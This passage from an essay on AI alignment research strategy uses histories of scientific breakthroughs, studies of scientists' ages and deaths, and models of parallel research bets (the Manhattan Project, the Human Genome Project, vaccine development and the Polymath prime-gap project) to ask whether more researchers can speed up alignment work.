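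Max Abraham, Gunnar Nordström and Gustav Mie worked on rival theories of gravity in the same years, and Michele Besso and Adriaan Fokker helped Einstein with particular calculations. That makes eight people in all, most of whom worked on the problem for only part of that time. Even if all eight had worked on it full-time for the eight years from 1907, the total would be 64 researcher-years.

**Quantum mechanics.** In 1900, Max Planck found that he could explain the spectrum of hot bodies if energy came in discrete amounts. Einstein applied the idea to light in 1905. Niels Bohr applied it to the atom in 1913, which he could do only because Ernest Rutherford had inferred the atomic nucleus from scattering experiments two years before. Bohr's theory worked for hydrogen but not for helium, and by the early 1920s physicists had found more failures. Werner Heisenberg replaced it in 1925 with a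 theory that had no electron orbits. Within about six months, Erwin Schrödinger published a theory that looked different but turned out to be equivalent. He had started from Louis de Broglie's suggestion that particles behave like waves. The main elements of quantum mechanics were in place by 1927.

Attendance at the Solvay conferences, where leading physicists came by invitation, gives a rough idea of how many people worked on quantum theory. About two dozen attended the first, on radiation and quanta, in 1911, and 29 attended the one in 1927. The true numbers were larger, particularly after 1925, when physicists everywhere took up quantum mechanics. But around 1910, relatively few people worked on radiation, and Planck could still place their views on a single spectrum, with himself in the middle.

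**Information theory.** Harry Nyquist in 1924 and Ralph Hartley in 1928, both working for the American telephone company AT&T, related the speed of a communication line to the number of different signals it could carry. Hartley measured information by the logarithm of the number of possible messages, but ignored that some messages are more likely than others. Claude Shannon wrote in a February 1939 letter that he was working off and on at a general theory of communication. During the war he worked on anti-aircraft control and cryptography at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm. He published the theory in 1948. It showed that every noisy channel has a capacity, and that suitable coding can make errors as rare as one likes at any rate below that capacity.

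Shannon noted in the same paper that Norbert Wiener, William Tuller and H. Sullivan had independently found similar formulas for the capacity of a channel with a common kind of noise. So part of information theory was a multiple discovery, although Wentworth's collection of highly counterfactual discoveries includes the theory. That brings the total to six people, but thousands of engineers worked on telephones, radio and telegraphy.

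**Plate tectonics.** In 1912, Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had drifted apart. According to *What Kind of Revolution Occurred in Geology*, hardly anyone took him seriously except some scientists, almost all from the Southern Hemisphere. His critics had some good reasons, since the forces he suggested were far too weak to move a continent. After the Second World War, ships mapped the ocean floor and its magnetism in detail. Around 1960, Harry Hess proposed that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards.

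In 1963, Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews pointed out that the spreading rock would record reversals of the earth's magnetic field as stripes on either side of a ridge. Lawrence Morley had the same idea independently, but journals rejected his paper. Evidence from magnetism and earthquakes convinced many geologists in 1966 and 1967. By 1968, several people had worked out how rigid plates move over the globe.

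The best source for numbers is the sociologist Peter Messeri's study of how earth scientists reacted to the theory. He examined the publications of 96 North American scientists who did relevant research in the 1960s and early 1970s. The worldwide number of such scientists must have been higher.

| Theory | Years | People | Chain of steps | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General relativity | 1907–1915 | About 8 | Equivalence of gravity and acceleration; curved space and time; mathematics of curvature; field equations | Mathematics unfamiliar to physicists, and a mistake |
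| Quantum mechanics | 1900–1927 | About 24 at the 1911 conference, 29 at the 1927 one | Energy in discrete amounts; the nucleus; Bohr's atom; its failures; a new mechanics | New experiments, then a missing concept |
| Information theory | 1924–1948 | 6, in an industry of thousands | Signalling speed; a measure of information; probability of messages; channel capacity | A missing concept |
| Plate tectonics | 1912–1968 | At least 96 in the 1960s | Drifting continents; maps of the sea floor; sea-floor spreading; magnetic stripes; rigid plates | Missing data |

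The headcounts measure different things, so ranking the theories by size or calculating output per person from the table would be a mistake. They do show that small groups can produce founding theories, but not that the groups had to be small.

The mathematics was less of an obstacle than one might expect, because much of it already existed. Einstein needed someone to tell him about the mathematics he used in general relativity. Heisenberg's 1925 paper used a strange rule for multiplying arrays of numbers, which his supervisor Max Born recognised as ordinary matrix multiplication. Shannon mostly used probability theory from well before 1948. In each case, people with different training could perhaps have saved some time.

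The delay in plate tectonics is harder to explain. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* reviews readings that follow Kuhn, that focus on how well the evidence supported each theory, and that emphasise social factors. If the evidence was decisive, geologists mainly had to wait for the surveys, but if social resistance was the main cause of the delay, a better reception for Wegener might have led people to look for the evidence earlier.

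### Do new ideas wait for a new generation?

Soares used quantum physics as one of his examples for the view that a field may have to wait for a new generation to correct its concepts, and the history partly supports him. In 1925, Heisenberg and Paul Dirac were 23 and Pascual Jordan was 22. Heisenberg had learned the old theory from Arnold Sommerfeld, who had done a lot to extend it, and he knew from working with it where it failed.

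However, Schrödinger was 38 when he published his version of quantum mechanics, and Born was 42 when he worked out matrix mechanics with Heisenberg and Jordan. Hess was in his fifties when he proposed sea-floor spreading. Einstein revised his own ideas to develop general relativity, without needing a new generation of physicists to do it.

The length of a generation also matters. New students arrive every year, so a field doesn't have to wait 25 years for somebody to grow up. Heisenberg's training took about five years, from entering university in 1920 to his 1925 paper. Twelve years passed between Bohr's model of the atom and that paper. If alignment needed three such rounds, one after another, they would take 36 years at that speed, but a field that trained more students at the start of each round might finish sooner.

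Planck made a related and more famous claim than Soares's, about who accepts new ideas rather than who produces them. He wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. If this is true, a field can have the right framework for decades without using it.

Messeri pointed out that Planck's own career is a poor illustration of his principle. The physicists who resisted his early work on thermodynamics came round in little more than ten years. Wilhelm Ostwald, one of the main opponents, was only five years older than Planck, while Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped persuade the others, was fourteen years older.

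David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's claim in 1978 on the reception of Darwin's theory in Britain. They followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859, when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, to 1869, according to Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities. The large majority came to accept evolution in that decade, and age made no difference to how quickly they did so. The few who still rejected it after 1869 were, on average, almost ten years older than those who had accepted it. So Planck was partly right about the last holdouts, but most British scientists accepted evolution before those holdouts died.

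Diamond later studied cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics in history. In *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics* (1980), he found that a scholar's year of birth explained less than 10% of the variation in acceptance, although the effect was statistically significant.

Messeri's results for plate tectonics are the opposite of what Planck would predict. Until 1963, when most geologists still rejected the idea of moving continents, the scientists who adopted it were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who didn't. In 1964 the difference was 23 years. The gap closed and then reversed only after opinion started to shift in 1966, with younger scientists converting faster. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, which calls the evidence on Planck's principle mixed, suggests that older scholars had more secure jobs and so risked less by holding an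 unorthodox view. Very few scientists adopted the theory before 1966, though, so the early averages depend on a handful of people.

If job security is the reason, alignment funders could offer more of it now. Researchers on one-year grants have good reason to work on whatever their senior colleagues already respect, so a large intake of newcomers on such grants may produce fewer new frameworks than a smaller number of researchers in secure posts.

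Younger researchers do seem more willing to try new ideas in everyday science. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* used the text of nearly all biomedical papers since 1946 to identify new ideas, and found that younger researchers were more likely to build on them. Papers with a young first author and an experienced last author, usually the head of the laboratory, were more likely to build on new ideas than papers by any other kind of team. In an alignment field that recruits quickly, experienced researchers may be harder to find for such teams than young ones.

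### What happens to a field when its leader dies?

Surveys of acceptance can't show what established scientists prevent others from doing. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) examined this using 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still active in research.

Azoulay and colleagues took each paper that a scientist's laboratory published in the five years before the scientist's death, used an algorithm that compares the content of articles to find closely related ones, and treated these as a subfield. They compared the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive. The two groups had followed similar paths before the deaths, so the deaths probably caused any later difference.

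After a death, papers by the scientist's former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Former co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by about 5%, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The main result is that other people took over the subfields, although *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* summarises the study as finding that they collapsed.

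The new papers were also unusually influential. The largest increase was in the most-cited papers, while the number of little-cited papers hardly changed.

| Citations compared with other papers of the same year | Change in papers by non-collaborators after a death |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
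| Top 1% | +38% |

The changes in the first three rows are within the margin of error. Most of the newcomers came from other fields, not from the dead scientist's rivals. They worked on the subfield's main topics but drew on different earlier work. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their influence over funding or journals to keep people out. Outsiders seem instead to have been reluctant to challenge them. However, fewer outsiders came in where the star's close collaborators controlled funding or publication.

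This matters for Soares's picture because the people who moved these subfields forward were already working scientists. They needed a chance to contribute, and nobody had to wait for a new generation of students to learn the new ideas. If the same is true of alignment, funders might get new approaches sooner by recruiting established researchers from other fields, and making sure they can disagree with the current leaders, than by adding many people who take their problems from those leaders.

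But the study is about biomedicine, which Azoulay and colleagues describe as normal science within a settled paradigm. They warn against applying the results to fields organised differently, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small. Theoretical alignment research looks more like mathematics than biomedicine. A 38% increase in top papers is also a modest acceleration, and it doesn't show whether any of those papers founded a new theory.

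### Problems with the four cases

All four cases ended in success. To estimate how long founding theories take, we should also count the problems that people gave up on or are still working on. Einstein spent roughly his last thirty years looking for a theory that would unify gravity and electromagnetism, and didn't find one. Physicists discovered high-temperature superconductors in 1986, and thousands have worked on them, but after more than thirty years they had not agreed on a theory of why the materials superconduct. Including such cases would make the times much longer, and the numbers of people much larger, than those in the table above.

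The date when work on a founding theory began is also chosen in hindsight. The geophysicist Xavier Le Pichon, one of the founders of plate tectonics, asks in *The "revolution" of Plate Tectonics* (2019) how scientists can tell at the time whether an upheaval is a passing revolt or a lasting revolution. Alignment researchers have the same difficulty, because someone may already have published the idea that later turns out to be the foundation, but nobody can yet know to count the years from it.

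Start dates are even more arbitrary than end dates, and any of the theories can look slow or fast depending on which events one chooses. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows, which general relativity later explained. Johann Balmer found the formula for hydrogen's spectral lines in 1885, and Bohr's atom later explained it.

| Theory | Earlier start | Years taken | Later start | Years taken |
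|---|---|---|---|---|
| General relativity | Mercury's anomaly, 1859 | 56 | Curved space and time, 1912 | 3 |
| Quantum mechanics | Balmer's formula, 1885 | 42 | Bohr's atom, 1913 | 14 |
| Information theory | Nyquist's paper, 1924 | 24 | Shannon's letter, 1939 | 9 |
| Plate tectonics | Wegener's proposal, 1912 | 56 | Sea-floor spreading, 1960 | 8 |

The later starting dates aren't necessarily more accurate, but they show that each theory arrived fairly quickly after a certain point. Someone with a deadline needs to know whether alignment has reached that point. If it has, a framework could arrive within about fifteen years even at the pace of the slowest of these cases, but otherwise that period may not have begun.

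The small numbers may also reflect a shortage of jobs. The world probably had fewer than 2,000 physicists in 1900, and most of them did experiments. Einstein developed his first ideas about gravity while working as a patent examiner. Nobody paid fifty theorists to work on gravity in 1908, so we can't say how much that would have helped.

### Would more people have been useless?

None of the four cases shows whether more researchers would have produced the theory sooner. People often cite general relativity as an example of slow, solitary thought, and Soares mentions it too. But Einstein, the only person with the central idea, published nothing on the subject for more than three of the eight years it took. Other physicists could have taken it up in that time. A mathematician could have shown him the right tools in 1908, and a knowledgeable critic might have persuaded him in 1913 that the equations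 he had rejected were right. However, he may have needed the two years he then spent on the wrong theory to understand what was wrong with it.

Almost everything needed for information theory was available except the central concept. Each additional person who thought about the general problem of communication would have had some chance of finding it, and Shannon could have had more time to work on it during the war. The experiments behind quantum mechanics partly had to happen in order, since Bohr's model of the atom depended on the discovery of the nucleus, but more laboratories could have done many of them sooner.

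Plate tectonics comes closest to a case where adding more theorists would have been useless. A hundred more geologists arguing about Wegener in 1930 would probably have changed little, because none of them could see the ocean floor. More people building better instruments and taking them to sea would have helped, and militaries interested in submarines eventually provided most of the funding for that work. If alignment theorists are waiting for evidence in the same way, hiring more theorists won't make it arrive sooner, but hiring people to build the tools and run the experiments might.

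## Can many independent bets make up for slow individual lines of work?

A field that can't speed up one line of work can use extra people to start others. Parallel bets are independent approaches to the same goal, pursued at the same time, when one success may be enough.

Unlike people who join an existing team, people who start a new approach don't take up that team's time or wait for its results. But the new approach has its own chain of steps, and starting it doesn't shorten the steps in any other approach. It only improves the chance that at least one approach finishes soon, or works at all.

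### How much time do extra lines save?

Suppose every line of research needs at least 10 years of work that has to happen in order. After that, it has about a 5% chance of succeeding in each year, so it succeeds after 20 more years on average. With n lines, the average wait for the first success is

10 + 20/n years

| Lines | Average wait for the first success | Chance of a success by year 12 | Chance of a success by year 15 | Average total effort in line-years |
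|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 10% | 22% | 30 |
| 4 | 15 years | 33% | 63% | 60 |
| 20 | 11 years | 86% | 99% | 220 |

Running more independent lines of work removes most of the waiting that is due to luck, but each line still needs at least 10 years. If AGI arrives in year nine, none will have succeeded, whether there are a hundred lines or one.

Running four lines instead of one takes twice as much effort and halves the wait, which is worthwhile for anyone with a deadline. Going from four lines to twenty takes another 160 line-years and saves four years, and adding more lines beyond that can save at most one more year. A field with twenty lines could gain more from larger teams than from more lines, unless the first 10 years of each line already consist only of steps that must be done in sequence.

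Lines of work also have to start early. One that begins in year six can't succeed before year 16 unless it uses results from an older line, and then the two are no longer independent.

### What if most lines are wrong?

The calculation above assumes that every line succeeds eventually. Some approaches to alignment may instead rest on a mistake, so that no amount of work would make them succeed. Suppose each line has an independent 5% chance of being sound, meaning that it would solve the problem if people finished it. The chance that at least one of n lines is sound is

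1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each line of work independently has a 5% chance of producing a sound approach, the chance that at least one does is about 51% with 14 lines and 90% with 45. So a field could be fairly confident of having a sound approach even though each line will probably fail.

The benefit of many bets depends on the lines failing for unrelated reasons. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all the lines share a fatal flaw, such as falsely assuming that a method which works on present AI models will still work on much more capable ones. To keep each line's overall chance of being sound at 5%, let that chance be 10% if the flaw is absent. The chance that at least one of n lines is sound is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which can't exceed 50%.

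| Lines | No shared flaw | Even chance of a shared flaw | 80% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% | 15% |
| 14 | 51% | 39% | 20% |
| 45 | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 20% |

A field can raise the cap by choosing lines that depend on different assumptions. If the 45 lines fall into three families of 15, and each family independently has a 50% chance of being flawed, the chance that at least one line is sound rises from 50% to 78%. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the MATS training programme for alignment researchers, argues for a varied portfolio of agendas. This arithmetic supports him as long as the agendas differ in their assumptions and not only in their methods.

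Researchers may share assumptions without meaning to. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin point out in *The simple economics of research portfolios* (1987) that many of the possible approaches to a scientific problem are public knowledge. Teams that read the same papers and choose from the same known approaches are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

The chance of success falls further when lines of work are both slow and likely to be unsound. If each of the 45 lines has a 5% chance of being sound, and a sound line takes at least 10 years and 30 on average, the chance of at least one success is only 39% by year 15 and 76% by year 30, even without a shared flaw. If the deadline comes before year 10, every line fails together, as it would with a shared flaw.

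### When are several lines worth the cost?

Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, studied this question in the 1950s. The best-known analysis is *Uncertainty, learning, and the economics of parallel research and development efforts* (Nelson, 1961). *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) goes through Nelson's main example, the development of a fighter aircraft.

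A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which takes a further $50 million and 20 months to develop, and a 60% chance of revealing a poor one, which takes $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and then develop only one. Nelson counted each month of delay as a $1 million cost.

| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
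|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0m | 58.0 months | $148.0m |
| 2 | $88.0m | 50.8 months | $138.8m |
| 3 | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $137.3m |
| 4 | $96.5m | 43.9 months | $140.4m |
| 5 | $103.9m | 42.3 months | $146.2m |

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one, because the second often saves the Air Force from developing a poor design. At the cost Nelson assigns to delay, building three is best. If a month of delay cost $5 million, five would be best, but no number of prototypes could shorten the project to less than 40 months.

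Scherer objected that Nelson had left out the option of building prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one. Building up to three this way has an expected cost of $80.4 million and an expected time of 65.7 months. Building three at once is expected to cost about $10 million more and take 19 months less. Whether the extra cost of parallel bets is reasonable depends on the deadline.

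Nelson's *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) recommended running parallel projects in the early, cheaper stages of a programme. It argued that this was most worthwhile when the technical advance was large, nobody knew which approach was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system. All three conditions plausibly hold for alignment. On the third, a few people can explore an idea for far less than it costs to train a leading AI model.

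*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reports that RAND's work also suggested the benefit of adding parallel trials falls quickly beyond three or four. That limit suits projects where each trial has a good chance of success. In Nelson's example, four prototypes have an 87% chance of including a good design, but four research lines with a 5% chance each have only a 19% chance of including a sound one.

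### Which line should come first?

A field that can't pursue every line of work at once has to choose an order. Weitzman (1979) solved a version of this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. In it, Pandora has several closed boxes, each with an unknown reward. She pays a fee to open a box, which may also take time. She can stop whenever she likes and keep the best reward she has found.

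Weitzman gave each box a "reservation price", the certain reward that would make Pandora indifferent between taking it and opening the box. She should always open the box with the highest reservation price next, and stop once she has a reward above the reservation price of every box still closed. If a box contains a reward R with probability p and is otherwise empty, and opening it costs c and takes no time, its reservation price is

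z = R − c/p

The rule can put a seemingly worse project first. Weitzman's example has two technologies that would do the same job, with an interest rate of 10% per period:

- Alpha costs 15 and takes one period. It saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability.
- Omega costs 20 and takes two periods. It has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing.

If the firm can develop only one, alpha is worth 55.5 and omega 19.7. But if it can develop them in turn, it should start with omega, which gives a plan worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. The firm stops if omega succeeds and develops alpha if it fails. The reservation prices, 58.0 for omega and 55.8 for alpha, give the same order.

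Weitzman concluded that people should investigate long shots early if their payoffs are large. This advice is weaker for alignment. Omega, the long shot in his example, comes first only because its prize is larger. If every line of work would produce the same result, such as a working solution to alignment, his formula ranks the lines by their chance of success per unit of cost.

Weitzman's model also leaves out parallel search, binding deadlines and rewards that depend on each other, all of which matter for alignment. Suppose the firm needs an answer within two periods, so it has no time to try alpha after omega fails. Running both at once is worth 55.9, slightly more than alpha alone. A deadline can therefore make it better to run the projects together, even though the firm should try them one after the other when it has time.

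### How did the Manhattan Project use parallel routes?

Nelson used the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, as one example of parallel development. Lenfle studied histories of the project to see what its managers did with the parallel lines of work after starting them.

An atomic bomb needs a material in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. Physicists knew of two candidates. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.72% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium, which Glenn Seaborg discovered in 1941, is easier to separate, but engineers had to produce it in nuclear reactors, and nobody had yet built one.

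In May 1942, five methods of producing bomb material looked equally promising to James Conant, one of the scientists overseeing the work. He warned his superior, Vannevar Bush, that dropping any of them might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Scherer puts the expected cost of each method at about $100 million.

General Leslie Groves took charge that September. When he asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need, they said within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer who has to prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. He went ahead with several production plants anyway, designing and building them while the research continued.

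The leaders did close one line of work, the centrifuge method of separating uranium. According to the Nuclear Museum, Conant called it the "weakest horse" in October 1942, and its supporters kept trying to revive it. Less than a year earlier, according to Scherer, it had been one of the two most promising methods.

The project's laboratory at Los Alamos, under Robert Oppenheimer, also worked on three designs for the bomb. The preferred design was the gun, which fires one piece of bomb material into another. A small group worked on a backup, implosion, in which explosives around a plutonium core crush it. An even smaller group studied a fusion bomb, which nobody expected to be ready during the war.

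By the spring of 1944, both routes were in trouble. None of the uranium plants was enriching its product enough. In April, Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor and found that the atoms split spontaneously five times as often as in earlier samples. In a gun-type bomb, the chain reaction would start before the two pieces had fully met, and the bomb would fizzle. By July, further measurements had convinced Groves and Oppenheimer that a plutonium gun would never work. The gun still suited uranium, but the project didn't have enough enriched uranium, and it had no working design for a plutonium bomb.

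Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory in two weeks to concentrate on implosion. He stopped work on the plutonium gun in a way that, for the next month, would let the staff return to it without losing more than a month. Implosion depended on how matter flows under pressure, a subject unfamiliar to many of the physicists, and the core had to collapse with perfect symmetry. Several teams worked on each part of the problem in overlapping ways. They settled the design around the end of February 1945 and tested it on 16 July, a year after the switch. It exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT.

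The uranium route recovered differently, by combining three methods that had been rivals. At the start, the project had rejected a separation method called thermal diffusion, but Philip Abelson had continued to develop it for the Navy. In June 1944, Oppenheimer suggested using it for slight enrichment, so that its product could feed the other plants. Groves gave an engineering firm 90 days to build 21 copies of Abelson's experimental plant. By April 1945, the best arrangement was to pass uranium through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation. The uranium bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August, and a plutonium implosion bomb fell on Nagasaki three days later.

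In the summer of 1944, none of the Manhattan Project's parallel bets had emerged as the winner. The project succeeded because its managers moved people between bets, combined some of them and added one they had earlier rejected. Combining the uranium plants was easy because they all produced the same substance, so one plant's output could be fed into another without a redesign. Lenfle argues that earlier writers had treated parallel development as a race in which managers wait and then pick the winner.

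With hindsight, either route alone would have been enough, since both led to a working bomb within about three weeks of each other, but nobody could have known that in July 1944. The routes also shared some risks. For example, all of them would have been late if the amount of material a bomb needed had been at the high end of the scientists' estimates. And this is a single famous success, backed by a government that gave it almost unlimited resources, so it can't show how often parallel bets succeed.

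### What does alignment lack by comparison?

The clearest difference from alignment research is that bomb and vaccine projects have had reliable ways to test their approaches. Scientists at Los Alamos could measure how often plutonium atoms split, and so ruled out the plutonium gun a year before anyone had a bomb. Engineers at the uranium plants could measure enrichment, and the test in July 1945 showed that implosion worked. Vaccine developers can compare candidates in a trial. But an alignment method may pass every test on today's AI models and still fail on much more capable ones.

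A poor test wastes most of the benefit of many bets. Suppose each of the 45 lines has an independent 5% chance of being sound, and the test passes every sound line but also one unsound line in ten. On average, between six and seven lines pass, and about two of them are sound. A developer who picks a passing line at random has a 34% chance of choosing a sound one, even though there is a 90% chance that one exists. Adding more lines barely helps, because it adds false passes too. If the test wrongly passed only one unsound line in a hundred, the chance would be 79%. Some of the researchers who could start a forty-sixth line would therefore do more good by improving the test.

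Alignment researchers may also lack time to move to the approach that turns out to work. Oppenheimer had a year between the switch to implosion and the test, which was enough because the implosion group had already made progress and the laboratory had many able scientists to add to it. If decisive evidence about alignment methods comes only from AI systems that are close to dangerous, and the approach that works still needs several years of sequential work by then, extra people can't finish it in time.

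Even with enough time, someone has to be able to move researchers between approaches. Lenfle thinks a powerful central management was indispensable to the Manhattan Project, since Groves and Oppenheimer were among the few people who could see all of it. Alignment researchers work for competing companies, universities and small non-profits, and nobody can reassign them all in two weeks. Funders can shift money, but more slowly.

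In alignment, combining approaches may be easier than picking the best one. For instance, researchers could use a tool that detects some kinds of deception to check models that others have trained by a different method. Like thermal diffusion, the tool could be useful without being good enough on its own. But if the tool and the training method fail on the same kind of model, using them together adds little.

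### Should a field commit early or keep spreading?

People commit early to get more effort behind the best idea. This can be right when a field has a strong favourite and the work on it divides well. Even then, a few long shots can be worthwhile. If the favourite has a 50% chance of being sound, adding ten other independent lines with a 5% chance each raises the chance that at least one is sound to 70%. But each line needs a research lead who can choose problems and direct others, and ten leads may be harder to find than the money to pay them.

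*Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (1969), by William Abernathy and Richard Rosenbloom, describes the usual alternative to committing early, which is to continue several approaches until the choice is clear. Weitzman, in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, made a related point about American plans to make liquid fuel from coal. He thought a "crash program" mentality led people to ask the wrong questions, and that governments should decide on research funding in stages instead of all at once.

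Scherer's figures show how much a planner can save by starting projects in stages. If each project has a 5% chance of success and the planner wants a 95% chance overall, the cheapest schedule over six periods is to start 6 projects, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, stopping after any success. That is 60 projects if nothing works, but only about 23 on average. The search lasts almost three periods on average, while running all 60 at once takes one. In another example, with a 1% chance per trial, spreading the trials over two periods was much more profitable than running them all at once, and further periods added little.

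When a field faces a deadline, how long it can explore ideas depends on how long the chosen ones take to develop. Suppose AGI is 20 years away, and turning a promising idea into something developers can use takes 500 researcher-years, which up to 100 people can share. A field of 100 people can do this in five years, so it can explore until year 15. If it can't tell which of two ideas is sound, it has to develop both with 50 people each, which takes 10 years, so it has to stop exploring in year 10. A field of 200 could develop both in five years and still explore until year 15. The extra 100 people give the field five more years to explore, even though no idea can be developed in less than five years.

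If the development work has a serial depth of 10 years, however, a field of any size has to choose by year 10. If the choice turns out to be wrong, the people on the unchosen lines can't just move to a new one, because it would need the same 10 years. This is a reason to keep a few people on the most plausible alternatives, as Los Alamos did with implosion. In July 1944 Oppenheimer could assign hundreds more people to implosion, but adding people then couldn't have replaced the small group's earlier work.

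## When has a large parallel effort shortened a hard problem?

Large efforts other than the Manhattan Project have also saved time, though the extra people did different things in each. In some, they repeated a known procedure many times. In others, they began work that might turn out to be useless, or improved on one person's idea.

### Splitting up a known method

The Human Genome Project began in October 1990 with the aim of reading human DNA, a sequence of about 3 billion chemical units called bases. Methods for doing this already existed, but they were slow and expensive. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), many scientists doubted that the project could meet its goals. Congress heard at the outset that it would cost about $3 billion and finish by the end of 2005, but it finished in April 2003.

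The Human Genome Project's laboratories spent much of the 1990s making maps of landmarks along the chromosomes to show where each stretch of DNA belonged. Each laboratory could then work on its own stretch without waiting for the others. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Human Genome Project Information Archive* lists the project's goals and results.

| Goal | Target | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
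| Genetic map (markers ordered by how often people inherit them together) | 600 to 1,500 markers | 3,000 | September 1994 |
| Physical map (short sequences with known positions) | 30,000 | 52,000 | October 1998 |
| Sequence of the gene-containing part of the genome | 95% | 99% | April 2003 |

Twenty universities and research centres in six countries did the sequencing for the Human Genome Project, according to NHGRI. The project aimed for a capacity of 500 million finished bases a year at under 25 cents each. It reached more than 1.4 billion a year at under 9 cents each, according to the US Department of Energy. At that rate, sequencing the whole genome takes a little over two years. If the capacity had been split equally among the 20 centres, one centre working alone would have needed about 43 years. The fall in cost suggests that better techniques also contributed to the speed.

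The known method could not assemble the roughly 8% of the genome that consists largely of long repeats. Researchers completed that part only in 2022, using machines that read much longer pieces of DNA. Until those machines existed, adding laboratories that used the old method would not have helped much.

### Starting the next step early

Vaccine developers usually finish one stage before paying for the next, because most candidates fail. In 2020, Covid-19 vaccine developers overlapped the stages. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US Congress's audit office, covers the American programme, which the government announced on 15 May 2020. It describes how companies ran some animal studies alongside human trials, combined or overlapped trial phases, and started large-scale manufacturing before they had the results. The government had committed about $13 billion by the end of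 the year, and in some cases it bore the risk that the doses would be worthless.

The programme backed six vaccines. Two received emergency authorisation in December 2020, each with an efficacy of about 95%. The first Americans outside the trials got their injections on 14 December, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome.

Some steps still had to happen in order. Every company tested its vaccine on a small group before moving to a large trial, and the authorisations relied on about two months of monitoring after the second dose. Adding volunteers speeds up only part of a trial. If a trial has to wait for 150 infections and 0.5% of the volunteers fall ill each month, the wait is three months with 10,000 volunteers and one month with 30,000, but the monitoring takes two months in either case.

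Production also fell behind. The goal was 300 million doses, but the companies had released 63.7 million by the end of January 2021. One factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that used to ship within a week, and companies had trouble finding trained staff.

The speed also depended on earlier work. In *Developing Covid-19 Vaccines at Pandemic Speed*, Lurie, Saville and colleagues (2020) attributed the fairly quick development of a 2009 H1N1 influenza vaccine largely to well-developed influenza-vaccine technology. They also pointed to recent growth in basic knowledge, such as genomics. Researchers identified HIV in 1983 but still had no licensed vaccine in 2020, despite decades of effort and a great deal of money.

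Manufacturers could start early because they already knew what to make and only had to find out whether it was worth making. In research, the next step often depends on what the previous one found. Suppose a chain has four year-long steps, and each can come out in ten ways that call for different next steps. To do all four in one year, people would have to carry out the second step in ten versions, the third in a hundred and the fourth in a thousand, which would take 1,111 researcher-years instead of four. With two possible outcomes per step, it would take 15. Researchers can prepare this way only for results that someone has thought of in advance.

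Mathematicians sometimes start early by proving what would follow if an unproven conjecture were true. For example, Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım showed that if a certain conjecture about how evenly primes are spread is true, then infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes differ by 16 or less.

### How did insight and group work alternate on prime gaps?

Without such an assumption, nobody could prove any limit on these gaps until May 2013. Yitang Zhang, who had published little in the area for over a decade, then proved that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes differ by no more than 70 million. (The twin prime conjecture, which is still open, says that the limit is 2.)

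Zhang hadn't tried to make his limit small, and other mathematicians began lowering it within a week or so. In June, Terence Tao of UCLA and others turned a blog discussion into a Polymath project, in which anyone can contribute to a problem in public. *The "Bounded Gaps Between Primes" Polymath Project* (Polymath, 2014) collected the participants' accounts. A dozen or two people worked actively in five groups, which Tao compared to a factory production line. Three groups worked on estimates of how evenly primes are spread. A fourth turned the estimates into a number, k, and a fifth looked for the narrowest suitable pattern of k numbers, whose width gave the new limit. For several weeks the limit fell almost daily.

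James Maynard, a young mathematician at Oxford, had kept away from the project's topic to avoid competing with it. That autumn he returned to ideas he had tried months earlier and saw how to get past the obstacle that had stopped him. Tao was independently reaching the same method. Maynard then joined the group for a second phase, which extended his method and ran his calculations faster and on more powerful computers.

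| When | Who | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Zhang, alone | 70,000,000 |
| Summer 2013 | The group | 4,680 |
| Autumn 2013 | Maynard, alone (Tao separately found the method) | 600 |
| Spring 2014 | The group, with Maynard | 246 |
| August 2026 | Julia Stadlmann, alone | 240 |

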